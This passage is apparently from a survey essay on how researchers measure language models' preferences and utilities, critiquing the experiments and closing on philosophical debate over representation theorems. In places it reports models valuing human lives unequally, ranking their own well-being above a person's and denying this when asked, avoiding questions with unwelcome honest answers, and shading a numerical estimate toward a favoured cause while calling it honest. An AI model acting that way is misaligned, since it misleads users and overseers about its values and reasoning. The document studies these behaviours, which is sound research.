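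Some lotteries had stated probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The researchers used a model's choices to estimate a utility for each lottery, as if it were one more outcome, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. If $100 has a utility of 0.4 and nothing has a utility of −0.6, the lottery's utility should be −0.1. More capable models had a smaller average error, with a correlation of −0.87 between capability and error.

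Other lotteries left the probabilities unstated. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average of the utilities of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by how likely each is to be the winner. The error was again smaller in more capable models. A mismatch in this test could come from the model's beliefs about the probabilities as well as from its utilities.

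This is useful evidence because distances inferred from noise need not agree with those inferred from gambles. But a small error means little when the two prizes are close in utility, because any model that ranks a lottery between its prizes will have an error smaller than the gap between them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also requires lotteries at every probability, which the researchers' finite list doesn't cover. They used the list only to check a scale they had already built by other means. A model could pass this check and still violate independence on lotteries outside the list, such as those in Allais's example.

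### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results concern how models trade one group's lives against another's. Here each outcome was a quantity of some good, such as a number of lives in a particular country. For each good, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the quantity. They then worked out which quantities of two goods have equal utility. If a is 1 for both goods and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one unit of the first is worth ten of the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

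By this method, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. In the first version, Mazeika and colleagues report that the model would give up about ten Christian lives for one atheist's life. In a separate comparison that measured well-being in years of healthy life, GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

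An exchange rate marks a point of indifference, so unlike the lottery test, it doesn't depend on the spacing of utilities. But it does depend on the curve when the quantities on offer don't include that point. The first version's chart of individuals contains an exchange rate of 6.4 × 10²¹, although the amounts of well-being on offer ranged only from about a tenth of a healthy year to ten healthy years. Choices among those amounts can't establish a ratio that large. At most, they could show that the model preferred the smallest amount for one person to the largest amount for another. The ratios of about ten between countries need much less extrapolation.

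### Choosing a task and then doing it

All these choices only stated a preference, since nobody received a kayak. Wang and colleagues required models to carry out what they chose. A model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its reply and then did that task. There were three experiments:

| Experiment | Options | Choices by each model | What the model did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter or longer | Two lengths of the same task, for six kinds of task | 900 | Completed the task |
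| Questions | 200 questions in ten categories | 900 of 19,900 possible pairs | Answered the question |
| Work tasks | 180 tasks from nine sectors of the economy | 720 of 16,110 possible pairs | Began the task |

In the first experiment, one option always had twice as many items as the other, from 5 against 10 up to 80 against 160 for most tasks. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Wang and colleagues compared how often a model chose the shorter version of tedious and creative tasks at the same output length. Most models chose it more often when the task was tedious, and this gap was larger in more capable models. The correlation between the gap and capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason first, and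 0.58 (not statistically significant) among the nine that never do.

The comparison with creative tasks shows that a preference for writing less does not alone explain the models' choices. But the two groups of tasks differ in more than tedium. Every temperature conversion has a right answer, so a longer list allows more mistakes, whereas no metaphor is strictly wrong. A model that avoided errors would also choose the shorter list of conversions, and more capable models may be better at judging where they are likely to make mistakes.

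For the second experiment, the researchers started with 537,360 questions from the website Quora. A language model labelled 40,000 of them and removed those that were harmful or hard to answer. The researchers then chose 180 by hand, 20 in each of nine categories, rejecting any with bad grammar, unclear phrasing or a very specialised subject. They added 20 synthetic "leisure" questions, including one about what makes fungi so special. To make these, they let models write about any topic they chose and had another model invent a question that each piece might answer.

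The leisure questions came first for nearly every model, followed by explanations of concepts and troubleshooting. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgements came near the bottom for all 20 models. The gap between the top and bottom categories was usually more than 600 points, so a model would choose the top one about 97% of the time.

The label "leisure" overstates this result. It shows that models prefer to answer questions whose answers resemble what they write when given no subject, but not that they want a rest from work. The question about fungi could equally be classed as an explanation of a concept. These 20 questions were also the only machine-written ones in the experiment, and some trace of that may have attracted the models.

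The design compared each question only with the questions of the same number in the other categories. This divided the 200 questions into 20 separate groups of ten. No choice compared questions from different groups, including any two from the same category, so the estimated distance between groups comes from the penalty on large utilities. The category averages are more reliable because every group contains one question from each category.

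In a larger set of 514 questions, Wang and colleagues estimated how individual features affected a question's score, holding others constant. A high chance that the asker would not welcome an honest answer lowered the score by 310 points, equivalent to odds of about 6 to 1 against the question. Obscenity lowered it by 463 points, and a high potential to be helpful raised it by 204.

The researchers call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy", because a model that avoids such a question never has to disappoint the person who asked it. However, the experiment doesn't show that the model would flatter the person if it had to answer. The labels are also uncertain, because each model labelled the questions itself and the 20 models agreed only moderately. Questions that invite an unwelcome answer may also lack the details needed for a good one, and models may avoid them for that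 reason instead.

Wang and colleagues took the work tasks from GDPval, a set of 220 realistic assignments from 44 occupations, using 20 from each sector. Models generally preferred professional, scientific and technical work, and ranked real estate lowest. They agreed less about work than about questions, with a typical rank correlation between two models of 0.53 for sectors of work and 0.79 for categories of question.

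### Does starting the task make a choice consequential?

In the first two experiments, the model completed what it chose in the same reply, so its choices had consequences. In the third, the researchers cut off the output after 300 tokens (word fragments) to save money. The model had no way to detect the cutoff when it chose, so it had as much reason to choose carefully as in the first two experiments.

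Wang and colleagues compare their method to economic experiments in which people receive what they pick and so have a reason to choose truthfully. But economists already know that their subjects want money, and nobody knows in advance whether it matters to a model which text it goes on to write. A person who chooses the long list loses an afternoon and may regret it later, whereas the model's conversation ends with its reply. If the work is no loss to the model, having to do it gives the model no more reason to choose carefully than a hypothetical question would.

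The requirement is still worth having because it ties the measurement to something that matters to users, namely which work a model will take on when it has a choice. It may also make the model consider what the task involves. Researchers could test this by asking about the same pairs with and without the requirement.

Models often recognise that they are being tested, and might then choose whatever they think the researchers approve of. Wang and colleagues reply that most of their pairs have no obviously right answer. This is plausible for metaphors and Roman numerals, but less so for obscene questions.

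### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic has tested the task preferences of its Claude models since Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Most of Gambee's tasks came from that first test. Wang and colleagues point out that the reports on Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos covered only five task properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview test, Anthropic used 3,600 synthetic tasks. Mythos Preview was the first Claude model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that offered more agency.

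Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, describes two tests. In one, the model chose between pairs of realistic tasks in a 50-round tournament, and Anthropic used its choices to rank 3,640 tasks. If each task appeared in one pair per round, the model made 91,000 choices, about 1.4% of the 6.6 million possible pairs.

For the other test, Anthropic wrote families of tasks that differ in only one property, such as difficulty. It then measured how often the model chose each version over a fixed set of reference tasks. This is better evidence of what drives a preference than a correlation across unrelated tasks, where harder tasks might also be more useful.

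All the Claude models tested avoided harmful tasks, and harmfulness had the largest effect of the properties that affected the models consistently. Mythos 5.1 also preferred tasks that call for invention, have high stakes or let it decide the outcome. It slightly preferred difficult tasks, but not the hardest ones. Its 20 highest-ranked tasks included reasoning about AI alignment and introspection, mathematics with a deadline and urgent personal requests. The lowest-ranked tasks included sabotage, harassment and manipulation.

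Anthropic does not mention an option to decline in either test. Some task has to come last in any ranking, so the tournament cannot show whether the model would rather do nothing than do a given task. Gambee's "do nothing" option made that comparison possible.

Anthropic also asked Mythos 5.1 to choose between changes to its own circumstances, such as being able to end conversations, and changes that made it more helpful or less harmful. It almost never chose a change to its own circumstances if that meant more than briefly annoying a user. When the alternative was greater helpfulness, it chose the change to its circumstances 25% of the time, compared with 14–41% for other Claude models. In 71% of those cases, it reasoned that the change would benefit users, although the researchers had meant to set its own interests against helpfulness. Excluding these responses lowered the rate to 13%.

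### One model, several personas

A language model can also play a character, and the character may have different preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 6,000 tasks from five existing collections, including everyday requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. In each trial, Gemma-3-27B or Qwen-3.5-122B, two models with public weights, chose which of two tasks to complete. Without further instructions, a model acts as the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. The researchers compared this default with other personas, including an evil one, by describing the character before the tasks.

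The utilities of the evil persona had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default assistant, so the two rankings were almost unrelated and slightly opposed, even though the same network produced both. A set of utilities for Gemma describes Gemma under a particular prompt, and the description is incomplete without that prompt.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for a common mechanism inside the network. They trained a linear probe, which predicts a task's utility from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity while it reads the task. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier found that such probes work better in larger models. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the default assistant, its predictions for new tasks correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

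They then applied the assistant's probe to the network's activity while it played the evil persona. If the probe detected only what the assistant likes, its predictions should have had a correlation of about −0.15 with the evil persona's utilities. The actual correlation was 0.24, which is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation, but positive. In a separate test on Gemma, the probe scored harmless replies higher than harmful ones under the default assistant, and lower under the evil persona. A probe trained on a different network, which represented only the content of the text, scored the harmless replies higher under both personas.

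The direction that the probe found also affects choices. When the researchers added it to Gemma's internal activity at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other, the chance of choosing the first task rose to 99%. Reversing the signs lowered that chance to 1%, and random directions had no effect. Although the direction was learned from the assistant alone, it also moved the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95%, on average, for six other personas.

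Strengthening the direction can make a model choose a task that goes against the instructions for its current character, so Gilg and colleagues doubt that the direction represents how well a task suits those instructions. They conclude that personas share some of the mechanisms for evaluating tasks, but each probe still works best for the persona it was trained on. They found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying every persona.

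## Do the measured preferences hold when the question changes?

Suppose the assistant chooses proving a lemma over writing a poem, but chooses the poem when the experimenter rewords the question. The assistant may have no stable preference. It may have a preference that depends on something the new wording changed, as Erna's choice about the apple depended on what else was in the basket. Or one of the questions may measure a habit, such as answering "A", instead of a preference.

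These explanations lead to different predictions. An agent without a stable preference should change its answer even when nothing relevant has changed. If an agent's preference depends on context, the same change of context should move its choices in the same direction each time. If the question is flawed, a better question should make the answers agree.

### Letting models answer "equal" or "depends"

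Because forced choices can hide an incomplete ranking, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested language models without requiring them to pick a side. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which earlier researchers had taken from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. They asked the models abstract questions about which of two values should generally take priority when they conflict, and also gave them 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each. When a model chose an action, the researchers counted a win for the values supporting it over the values supporting the other action.

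Each kind of question gives a ranking of the 16 values. Mahajan and colleagues compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. In versions where the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", these neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of a model's answers to the abstract questions.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
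|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 (405B) |
| Neutral answers available | Forced choice | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 (405B) |
| Neutral answers available | Neutral answers available | Near zero or negative for many models |

These results depend on Mahajan and colleagues' decision to drop neutral answers before ranking the values, because ties would have prevented a full ranking. When only the abstract questions allow neutral answers, dropping them probably removes noise. Without a neutral option, a model with no firm view on privacy versus creativity would have to pick one for some trivial reason, such as its position in the list.

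Dropping answers can also distort a ranking, because the abstract ranking uses each value's share of wins among the answers that remain. Suppose privacy wins 12 comparisons and loses three, while creativity wins one and the model answers "depends" to the other 14. Creativity then ranks above privacy, with a 100% share of wins based on one answer, compared with privacy's 80% based on 15.

The problem is worse when the dilemmas also allow neutral answers. A model that answers "depends" in 98% of the dilemmas gives only 60 answers that can be used to rank 16 values, and Mahajan and colleagues excluded only models that were neutral more than 99% of the time. Two unrelated rankings of 16 values have a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 in 95% of cases. With so few answers, we would therefore expect a correlation near zero whether or not the model's stated values guide its choices.

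The neutral answers are better evidence. "Depends" is a sensible reply to an abstract question about privacy and truthfulness, and it suggests a preference that varies with the situation. That explanation works less well for a dilemma, which already describes the situation. A model that gives a neutral answer to a dilemma may be indifferent, it may find the two actions incomparable, or its training may have made it reluctant to take sides on moral questions. An experimenter could reword the dilemmas that drew neutral answers several ways and force a choice each time. If the model kept choosing the same action, the neutral answer would have concealed a preference. If its choices varied, she could make one action slightly better, as in Savage's test for ties, and see whether the model then chose it consistently.

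Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting a model's own stated ranking into its instructions and telling it to follow that ranking strictly. Agreement between the ranking and the model's choices in the dilemmas often fell, and it fell consistently for Claude models. This counts against the idea that models have a firm ranking and just fail to apply it. However, the instructions told the model to compare only the highest-ranked value on each side, so a model that normally weighs several values together would have had to decide in an unfamiliar way.

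### Making an option better step by step

An agent that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this principle to test language models. They turned each outcome they took from *Utility Engineering* into a ladder of seven statements, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Only one property, such as the severity of a recession, changes along a ladder. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the statements, human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision, and checks with GPT-5.5 reduced 146 ladders to 100.

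The models compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 series of seven choice frequencies for each model. Ajayi and colleagues counted a series as coherent if the model never chose a higher step less often than the step below it. On average, 59.5% of series were coherent. The 16 model configurations ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, which had no training as an assistant, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

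When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. A large enough reversal therefore creates a cycle, in which a model prefers step 5 to step 4, step 4 to some other statement, and that statement to step 5.

The best reply is that the test is very strict, since a single small dip makes a whole series fail. If the frequency had an independent 8% chance of falling at each of the six transitions, only about 61% of series would pass. The choices look much more orderly on less demanding measures. In 77.2% of series, the choices had a statistically significant trend along the ladder, and on average, a curve that moves in only one direction accounted for 93% of the variation in the frequencies.

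The test is also too lenient in one respect. A flat series passes, so a high pass rate alone doesn't show that a model responds to the improvements. A model that always answered "A" would choose every step 50% of the time and get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6's frequencies changed little from step to step, and with reasoning it had the highest pass rate but the lowest share of significant trends, at 58%. Its choices could still be sensible, since one of the 30 statements may be better than every step on a ladder.

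The lowest score, the base model's, is misleading for a different reason. Ajayi and colleagues calculated that model's frequencies from its internal probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure, whereas counting 20 answers hides dips that small. The base model showed a significant trend in 87.4% of series.

Ajayi and colleagues found no evidence that coherence increases with model size. Among the GPT-5.4 models without reasoning, the smallest passed 25.3% of series, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but it lowered the pass rate of GLM-4.5's hybrid version from 79.5% to 70.7%. Comparisons within one family are weak evidence against the broader trend that Mazeika and colleagues reported, especially because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

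Models did worst on religion and personal freedom, and best on life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data, and argue that ordinary noise would have affected every subject equally. But only one ladder concerned religion, three concerned personal freedom and four concerned life and species, so a few badly written steps could explain the difference.

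On the whole, these results fit a preference that follows the changing property but also responds to details of wording. To measure the effect of wording separately, an experimenter could write seven paraphrases of one step and count how often the model's choices change between them.

### Prices for items and prices for exchanges

An experimenter can ask how much better one option is in dollars, instead of asking which is better. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six language models a short description of a user's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. An item question asks for the highest price the user would pay for something. An exchange question presents two items with listed prices and asks how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between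 the two offers.

Let U(x) be the value of item x to the user in dollars. If x costs p, the offer is worth U(x) − p. For an exchange from x at price p to y at price q, the answer should therefore be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $300 for one flight and up to $420 for another, and the listed prices are $220 and $360. The first flight leaves her $80 better off and the second $60, so the second would have to be $20 cheaper to be equally good. If the model also answers that the second could cost $30 more and still be as good as the first, its answers differ by $50 and imply that different flights are better.

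Ford and colleagues asked 300 questions 15 times each and looked for the dollar values that best reproduced a model's average answers. They did this separately for nine user descriptions, three each for flights, apartments and hotels. For five of the six models, even the best-fitting values missed the answers by more than chance would explain for every description. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 (27B), this happened for four of the nine. The typical remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels.

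Part of the difference between hotels and the other items comes from the design. With 19 flights, Ford and colleagues could adjust 19 values to fit 38 average answers for each user. With only three hotel rooms, they could adjust three values to fit 23 answers. The hotel offers also combined ratings and prices in unusual ways, including a half-star room for $1,000. A model might treat the price as information about the room, but item questions don't mention a price, so the same room could have a different value in each format without the model's preferences being inconsistent.

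Changing the question format affected the distances between options much more often than their order. Depending on the model, answers to exchange questions differed significantly from the amounts implied by item questions in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, but the two formats clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six of them. The models also sometimes gave a different total when Ford and colleagues split one exchange into two smaller ones, though this rarely changed which offer came out ahead.

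These amounts are estimates of what somebody else would pay, so they are weak evidence of whether the models have stable preferences of their own. They do show that an experimenter who asks for dollar amounts can't assume another way of asking would put the options the same distance apart. People are also inconsistent when they say what they would pay, and Ford and colleagues did not test whether the models are less consistent than people.

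### Offering preferred outcomes as rewards

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for rewards they want more, as people often do. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, using the same kind of pairwise choices as Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes were government policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, country or animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Within a group, utility rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved, a much more orderly result than Ajayi and colleagues found for changes in quality.

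The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Zhou and Ackerman presented each task as a contest and told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won. Each model wrote texts in pairs, one for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

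The same procedure allowed Zhou and Ackerman to test other influences on quality:

| First version of the prompt | Second version | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urges the model to make its best effort | No urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
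| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

These percentages leave out ties. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes ended in a tie, so the effect on all the texts was even smaller than 51.2% suggests.

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several simple explanations. Urging the models improved their texts, so they were not already writing as well as they could. Preferred outcomes did no better than the standard prompt, which promised money for a children's hospital and included no urging. The share of wins for preferred outcomes did not rise steadily with the gap in utility, although it was 57.3% in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

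A harder objection is that the models may not have believed the promise. Suppose extra care raises a model's chance of winning by d, and its credence that the sponsor will pay is c. The expected gain from extra care is then

c × d × (utility of the outcome − utility of no outcome)

If c is close to zero, even a very large utility gives the model almost no reason to write better. A model could reasonably doubt that an essay contest would save 1,000 lives. Harmful outcomes promised in the same kind of contest did change the quality of the texts, which suggests that the models didn't simply ignore the promises. But training to avoid harmful requests could make a model write worse whenever a prompt mentions something harmful, whether or not the model believes it.

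The effect of urging shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. But asking for maximum effort is an instruction, and models learn to follow instructions, so we can't conclude from this result that the models wanted to please the person urging them more than they wanted to save lives.

Finally, an agent can have preferences that don't affect how well it works. A conscientious translator may prefer some clients to others and still do equally good work for all of them. Training for helpfulness could similarly lead a model to work equally well whichever outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman's results are strong evidence that the fitted utilities did not act as incentives in these contests, but weaker evidence that the models had no preferences between the outcomes.

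### Advice, refusals and estimates

Some behaviour does follow measured preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied five language models from two developers, which they did not name. The models chose between 72 entities that could receive donations, and also ranked 36 of them directly. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

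Slama and colleagues then asked the models, in separate conversations, which of two entities a user should give money to. The advice correlated with the models' preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

These correlations are high partly because the questions are similar. A model that considers one charity more effective than another will probably name it both when asked which it prefers and when asked where a user should donate. Refusing is less similar to stating a preference, but a model might both rank controversial entities low and be more cautious about them. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that they measured correlations and did not show that preferences caused the behaviour.

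The effects on performance were weak, as in Zhou and Ackerman's contests. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and each correct answer would supposedly help a user win money for one of the entities. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The model with the strongest correlation improved only from 88.9% to 89.5%. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required web searches or hacking, but they tested only ten entities on those tasks and could have missed a small effect.

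A model's values can, however, affect its answers to questions where they should be irrelevant. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a bet with a friend would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise, or the reverse. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that helped the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, started from 54 million spots and revised its estimate several times until it reached 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million. In its summarised reasoning, it repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

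The model can decide where the money goes in the bet by choosing a number, while a better essay only improves its chances against unknown rivals in an essay contest. This difference may matter. A good cause and a bad cause also differ more sharply than most pairs of outcomes in Zhou and Ackerman's main test. The bet is closer to their test of harmful outcomes, which did have an effect.

Another of Betley and colleagues' experiments used milder preferences. Models first stated which leisure activities they preferred. In separate conversations, a user asked them to choose randomly between two activities. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the one they had said they preferred. In an exploratory experiment, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. If other researchers confirm that result, Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion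 does not extend to every kind of work.

### No preference, or one that depends on context?

Random answering cannot explain the agreement between different questions in Slama and colleagues' experiment, or the 97.3% accuracy within ladders. If some models lack stable preferences, that is more likely to show when two options are close. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence of this. Models rated their motivation for many tasks, and in separate sessions chose one of two tasks and carried it out, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average than the other, but when its choice changed, the two ratings did not differ significantly.

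Experiments that change the setting and find a consistent shift give clearer evidence of context dependence. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium option after a cue suggesting pleasure as after one suggesting practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat rather than a normal purchase raised the rate of choosing the premium option by 248%, while paying with a gift card instead of a bank account raised it by 36%. Every model shifted in the same direction, and people respond to such cues similarly.

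*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable shift in games where one player decides how to divide a sum with another. Most models favoured equal shares but moved towards maximising payoffs when the researchers hid the social context. Gilg and colleagues measured a more extreme case, in which rankings differed between personas.

Calling a change of answer a context-dependent preference is useful only if an observer can say in advance which features of the context matter and predict new choices from them. Otherwise, she could explain away any conflict by redescribing the options, as with Erna's apple. The cues about pleasure and practical use meet this standard better than the scattered reversals on Ajayi and colleagues' ladders.

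Even a predictable shift does not always mean that an agent wants something different. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from single decisions and from strategic games. Models appeared to care more about their partner's payoff and about the environment in the single decisions than in the games. Context may have changed how much they cared, but choices in a game also depend on what a player expects the other player to do. A model that cares about its partner might still refuse to cooperate if it expects the partner to take advantage of it, and an experimenter who misjudged that expectation would underestimate how much the model cares.

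## Do choices settle what an agent believes and wants?

On one view, choices settle what an agent believes and wants because its beliefs and desires just are the ones that best rationalise its choices. If the assistant chooses exactly as it would with a credence of 0.75 in rain, it has that credence, whatever goes on inside it. Elliott describes the usual version of this view, which philosophers call the interpretive use of representation theorems. On this version, a person's credences and utilities are those under which her dispositions to choose maximise expected utility, provided these dispositions satisfy a theorem's axioms. Ramsey and Savage developed their theorems partly for this purpose, and Patrick Maher later built a theory of graded belief on the same idea.

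A broader view, called interpretationism, doesn't rely on the theorems. Its best-known defenders, Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, held that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) quote Robert Stalnaker's version, which defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The bet on rain involved the same dependence, since it limited the assistant's credence only in relation to its utility for writing a poem.

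Realists disagree with both views. They think credences exist independently of preferences and help to cause them, so two agents could make the same choices for different reasons.

### Other beliefs that fit the same choices

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that if degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability can explain an agent's preferences, so can degrees of belief that break those laws, as long as we change the decision rule to match.

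Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.75 in rain, and we multiply each of its credences by 9 and add 1. Its degrees of belief are then 7.75 in rain, 3.25 in no rain and 10 in anything certain. Unlike probabilities, they aren't additive, since 7.75 and 3.25 add up to 11 rather than 10. We also change the rule for valuing an act. For each outcome, we multiply its utility by the degree of belief in the event that produces it and subtract the utility once, then add up the results. If tasks A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the bet (A if rain, C if not) has a value of 7.75 × 1 − 1 = 6.75, and task B for certain has a value of 10 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 4.5. These values are nine times the expected utilities, 0.75 and 0.5, and the same is true of every other act, so the assistant makes the same choices under either description.

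We could reply that these are two ways of writing down the same beliefs. Zynda thought that anyone who says this can treat as real only what all the possible descriptions share, which he took to be the ranking of the agent's beliefs by confidence. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that a ranking is not enough, because we also need to be able to say that someone thinks one event *much* more likely than another, or that one person is more confident of an event than another person is.

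In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott accepts that the two descriptions are equivalent but denies that this leaves only the order of the credences. We could record the length of a stick as 10 to the power of its length in metres. Sticks of 2 and 3 metres would then be recorded as 100 and 1,000, and we would multiply these numbers, instead of adding them, to find the combined length. The distances between lengths would still be real, but we would read them from the numbers differently. Zynda's numbers are similarly another way of writing the same credences.

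Elliott counts two descriptions of an agent as equivalent if we can translate credences and utilities separately, number by number, and always get the same preferences. Some alternatives fail this test, including the earlier description of the assistant as having a credence of 0.5 in rain and utilities that vary with the weather. It fails because the translation would have to turn Task A's single utility into two different numbers.

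Another alternative is an assistant whose credences are the squares of the original ones, 0.5625 in rain and 0.0625 in no rain. When it evaluates a bet, it weights the better prize by the square root of its credence in getting that prize. For the bet on rain, that weight is 0.75, so it values the bet exactly as the original assistant does. On the usual reading, this assistant is less confident of rain than the original and more attracted to risk. Unless we assume a decision rule, we could not tell from any choice among acts which of the two assistants we have. Zynda's own example is thus weaker than it first seems, but his conclusion that choices fit more than one psychology still holds.

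### Does a representation describe a mind?

A theorem shows that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility with certain credences, but not that the agent actually has them. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to describing a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her to be in danger, yet he still prefers to keep her safe. Applying the theorem to his preferences would yield his old credences and utilities, which no longer describe his mind.

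Someone who thinks preferences determine beliefs and desires will say this could never happen to Holmes. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an additional assumption, and ask whether it is an empirical claim or a definition.

As an empirical claim, the view that people maximise expected utility conflicts with a good deal of psychology. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Many also violate expected utility theory in Allais's example. Beliefs affect emotions and memory as well as choices, and emotions can interfere with a belief's effect on choices. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room to avoid brushing one off her desk. The claim that people *approximately* maximise expected utility is safer, but Meacham and Weisberg argue that rival theories, such as cumulative prospect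 theory, approximate people's choices better.

If the assumption is a definition, it cannot be false. But "credence" and "utility" would then no longer mean belief and desire in the ordinary sense, and most people would have no credences or utilities because their preferences violate the axioms. The advice to maximise expected utility would also be empty, since anyone who had credences and utilities in this sense would already be following it.

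Arguments that use these theorems to justify norms of rationality have a similar gap. The usual argument is that rational preferences satisfy the axioms, so a rational agent has probabilistic credences and maximises expected utility. Suppose drinking a glass of whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. Jones fails to maximise his own expected utility, yet his preferences may satisfy every axiom, because a consistent puritan could have the same ones.

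David Christensen tried to close this gap with a norm that links belief to preference. If you are more confident of one event than of another, you ought to prefer to stake a desirable prize on the first. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this norm restricts only the order of an agent's credences. If we replace every credence p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2, then 0 becomes −1, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.75 becomes 2. The order is the same, so the agent still satisfies Christensen's norm, but the new numbers are not probabilities.

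The argument about norms seems sound. The psychological evidence is a weaker objection to reading beliefs from choices, because it counts against only one decision rule, expected utility. An interpreter who accepts cumulative prospect theory could use that instead, and Meacham and Weisberg set aside representation theorems for such theories. The evidence also comes from people, so it doesn't settle how well expected utility describes other agents. But in either case, the interpreter needs some reason beyond the choices themselves to prefer one rule to another.

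### Lewis's argument

The American philosopher David Lewis allowed the interpreter more information. She may use everything an agent experiences and does, and what it would have done if its experiences had been different. Lewis assumed that a typical agent maximises expected utility and updates its credences on its evidence. He argued in 1983 that radically different beliefs and desires still fit all this information.

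Elliott illustrates the argument with three possible worlds. Suppose the assistant can prove a lemma and send it off, but will never find out who reads it. Here are two sets of credences and values for the worlds in which it sends the proof:

| Who reads the proof | First credence | First value | Second credence | Second value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| One colleague | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
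| A whole seminar | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

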